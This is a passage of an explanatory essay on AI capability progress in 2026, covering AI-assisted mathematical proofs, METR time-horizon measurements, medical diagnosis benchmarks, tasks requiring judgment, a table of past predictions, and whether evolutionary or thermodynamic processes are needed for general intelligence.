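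Here the ceiling does concern ability, because R measures how often the model solves problems. But different training recipes had different ceilings, so a plateau in reinforcement learning may reflect the limit of one recipe rather than the limit of gradient descent.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in reinforcement learning had sped up progress but produced no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute budget. If reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% while the whole budget quadruples, it gets 200 times as much compute. After that, its compute can't grow much faster than the budget.

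A trained model can also give better answers when it uses more computation on each question. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a model continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, which raised its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. Repeated attempts help even more when a computer can check the answers. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Without a checker, someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones.

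*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. In this condition, it did about half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved nearly the whole test. With reasoning and tools, as described below, the same model finishes tasks that take about a week. The tasks differ, so the ratio between these times means little, but much of the model's ability clearly depends on computation after training.

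### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof, which consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI's models had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

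Alpöge supplied part of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting, then steered the search towards a setting where he could try to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Williams also mentions a rival 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and mathematicians are still checking. The proof by Alpöge and Claude is so long and rough that nobody can yet say how much new mathematics it contains.

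The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence of what a model can do alone. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and Lean has checked the result.

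OpenAI had announced its own refutation on 26 October, a day earlier. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

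In November, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as a budget or a number of lorries. Its number of steps grows moderately with the size of the problem and does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional solid.

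Microsoft tested a less formal skill, medical diagnosis, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. Each case had a known answer, and the simulation did not include examining or talking to a real patient.

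### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, and b sets how steeply P falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at half of the 40-hour tasks and 80% of the 10-hour ones.

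Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon measured on METR's software tasks was about five hours in January 2026. By November, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* reported early in the year, so the slowdown it predicted has not yet appeared.

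The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

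A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

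Horizons on ordinary work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with internal company data. Faisal reports that Naam's figures at 80% success are about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap may exist because some requests at work are impossible or too vague to complete. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length in the formula with b = 1. If about 19% are impossible, the horizon falls 33-fold, so impossible tasks alone could explain a gap that large. Naam may still be right that the benchmark overstates how much ordinary work a model can do unaided, but these figures aren't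 enough to tell.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR's newer tests include work that calls for judgment, such as designing evaluations that its own researchers could use. The researchers found none of the models' designs good enough, Faisal reports. The best, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate.

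Models seem to be improving even more slowly at choosing between research ideas. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

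The results are similar for office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models.

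A likely reason is that reinforcement learning requires a signal of which attempts succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Evolutionary methods need such a signal too. Survival provides one for living things, but it doesn't show which of two research proposals is better.

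### Old predictions and what happened

Few critics have said exactly what gradient-trained systems would fail to do, but Yann LeCun did in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, however powerful it was. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text could answer questions about such situations.

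Most other dated predictions are about when something would happen. Williams reports two about famous mathematical problems, one by the mathematician Terence Tao and one by a panel of forecasters with good track records. Cotra and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisit their own earlier forecasts, and ryan_greenblatt looks back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025.

| Prediction | When | Outcome |
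|---|---|---|
| Models trained on text will never learn that a pushed table carries its objects along (LeCun) | January 2022 | Wrong within about a year or so |
| Models could reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | Before August 2025 | Too optimistic |
| The longest software horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | About a working week by November |
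| Models that don't write out their reasoning could pass a seven-minute horizon by 2028 (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*) | 2026 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |
| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 (Tao) | 2026 | November 2026 |
| There is a 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls in 2026 (forecasters) | 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis fell in November |

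Experts have underestimated these systems more often than they have overestimated them, at least on problems with checkable answers. But this is a small set of predictions, and people best remember the ones that were strikingly wrong. Naam's figures suggest that forecasts about ordinary work may have overestimated the systems.

Only LeCun predicts that something is impossible, and his prediction concerns learning from text, so even its failure is little evidence about evolution or physics. The people who think another process is necessary have mostly not dated their predictions. Jaeger expects general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory, and Extropic expects digital AI to level off, but neither says by when. Chollet's puzzles came closest to a fair test, and the top scores on all three versions are now above 95%.

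### What else goes into a frontier model

The recorded capability gains come from whole systems, and gradient descent is only one part of each. Little is public about how Anthropic and OpenAI trained the internal models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

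Makers of open models have published the most detailed accounts of how models are trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it reported training that model further with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that earlier sections compared with evolution strategies. A version that learned to reason by GRPO alone improved from about 16% to over 70% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also tried adding a tree search like the one in Go programs but couldn't get it to work well. Gradient updates can evidently produce a large gain in reasoning without explicit search, though newer, stronger systems may use undisclosed methods.

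Some of the other ingredients involve chance. A network's weights need different starting values, because two units with identical connections would receive identical gradients and never learn different things. Developers usually draw these values at random, but they don't have to. Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar trained image networks well from starting weights of zeros and ones in *ZerO Initialization* (2022). Geiping and colleagues removed the random batches from SGD in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022) and matched its accuracy on small photographs by adding a term to the loss. Both experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models, but they make it unlikely that this kind of randomness is essential.

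Reinforcement learning looks more like evolution, because a model makes varied attempts and training favours the successful ones. A mathematical search with a proof checker works similarly but doesn't change the model. In both cases, the attempts vary while one set of parameters persists, and the goal is fixed in advance. If this counts as evolution, current training is already evolutionary.

The effect of human choice is the hardest to separate from that of gradient descent. Engineers' trial and error with designs is a kind of selection, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Nobody has built a frontier model without such human choices, so the record can't show that gradient descent alone would have been enough. Gradient descent also needed data that people wrote.

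The results so far can't have required ingredients that developers didn't use. Extropic's Z1 chip, for example, can't have contributed, because early access to it begins in 2027. The human search over designs also differs from the open-ended evolution that critics recommend, because it has few candidates, intelligent designers, and tests that everyone can aim for. Progress may still need some form of selection, but developers already supply that, so this need gives no reason to expect them to get stuck.

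### What the record refutes

If general intelligence means good performance across many tasks, some of the abilities involved don't require a living body, thermodynamic hardware or an evolving population of networks. A system with none of these can find a proof that eluded experts for decades, or diagnose hard cases better than generalist doctors. None of the three is needed for such work in principle, or in practice, because companies have already paid for the work.

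Whether the two claims of necessity have been refuted for general intelligence as a whole depends on what counts as general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think current language models meet a reasonable standard. If the models do, both claims fail for all of these processes, except the weak claim about some selection among designs. If a generally intelligent system must be able to do any desk job as well as a competent employee, Hong's results suggest that no model qualifies yet, so neither claim has been refuted. The growth in time horizons makes it less plausible that another process is needed for work with checkable results. For work that depends on judgment, there is less evidence and progress is slower.

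The critics have a stronger case under Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns and so counts a model's training. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3.5 billion words in 80 years. DeepSeek's model trained on thousands of times as much. The record of scaling therefore doesn't refute the claim that, in practice, human-like efficiency needs a process other than gradient descent. It also gives no reason to think that evolution or special hardware would provide that efficiency, since biological evolution was far slower than gradient descent. No result from 2026 supports the stronger claim that gradient descent can't reach such efficiency in principle.

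Agency in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense requires a system that maintains itself, so proofs and test scores can't refute the claim that such agency needs evolutionary processes or the claim that it needs thermodynamic ones.

On all three readings, evolutionary or thermodynamic processes could also be useful without being necessary, because none of these results compares systems with and without such a process when both use the same resources.
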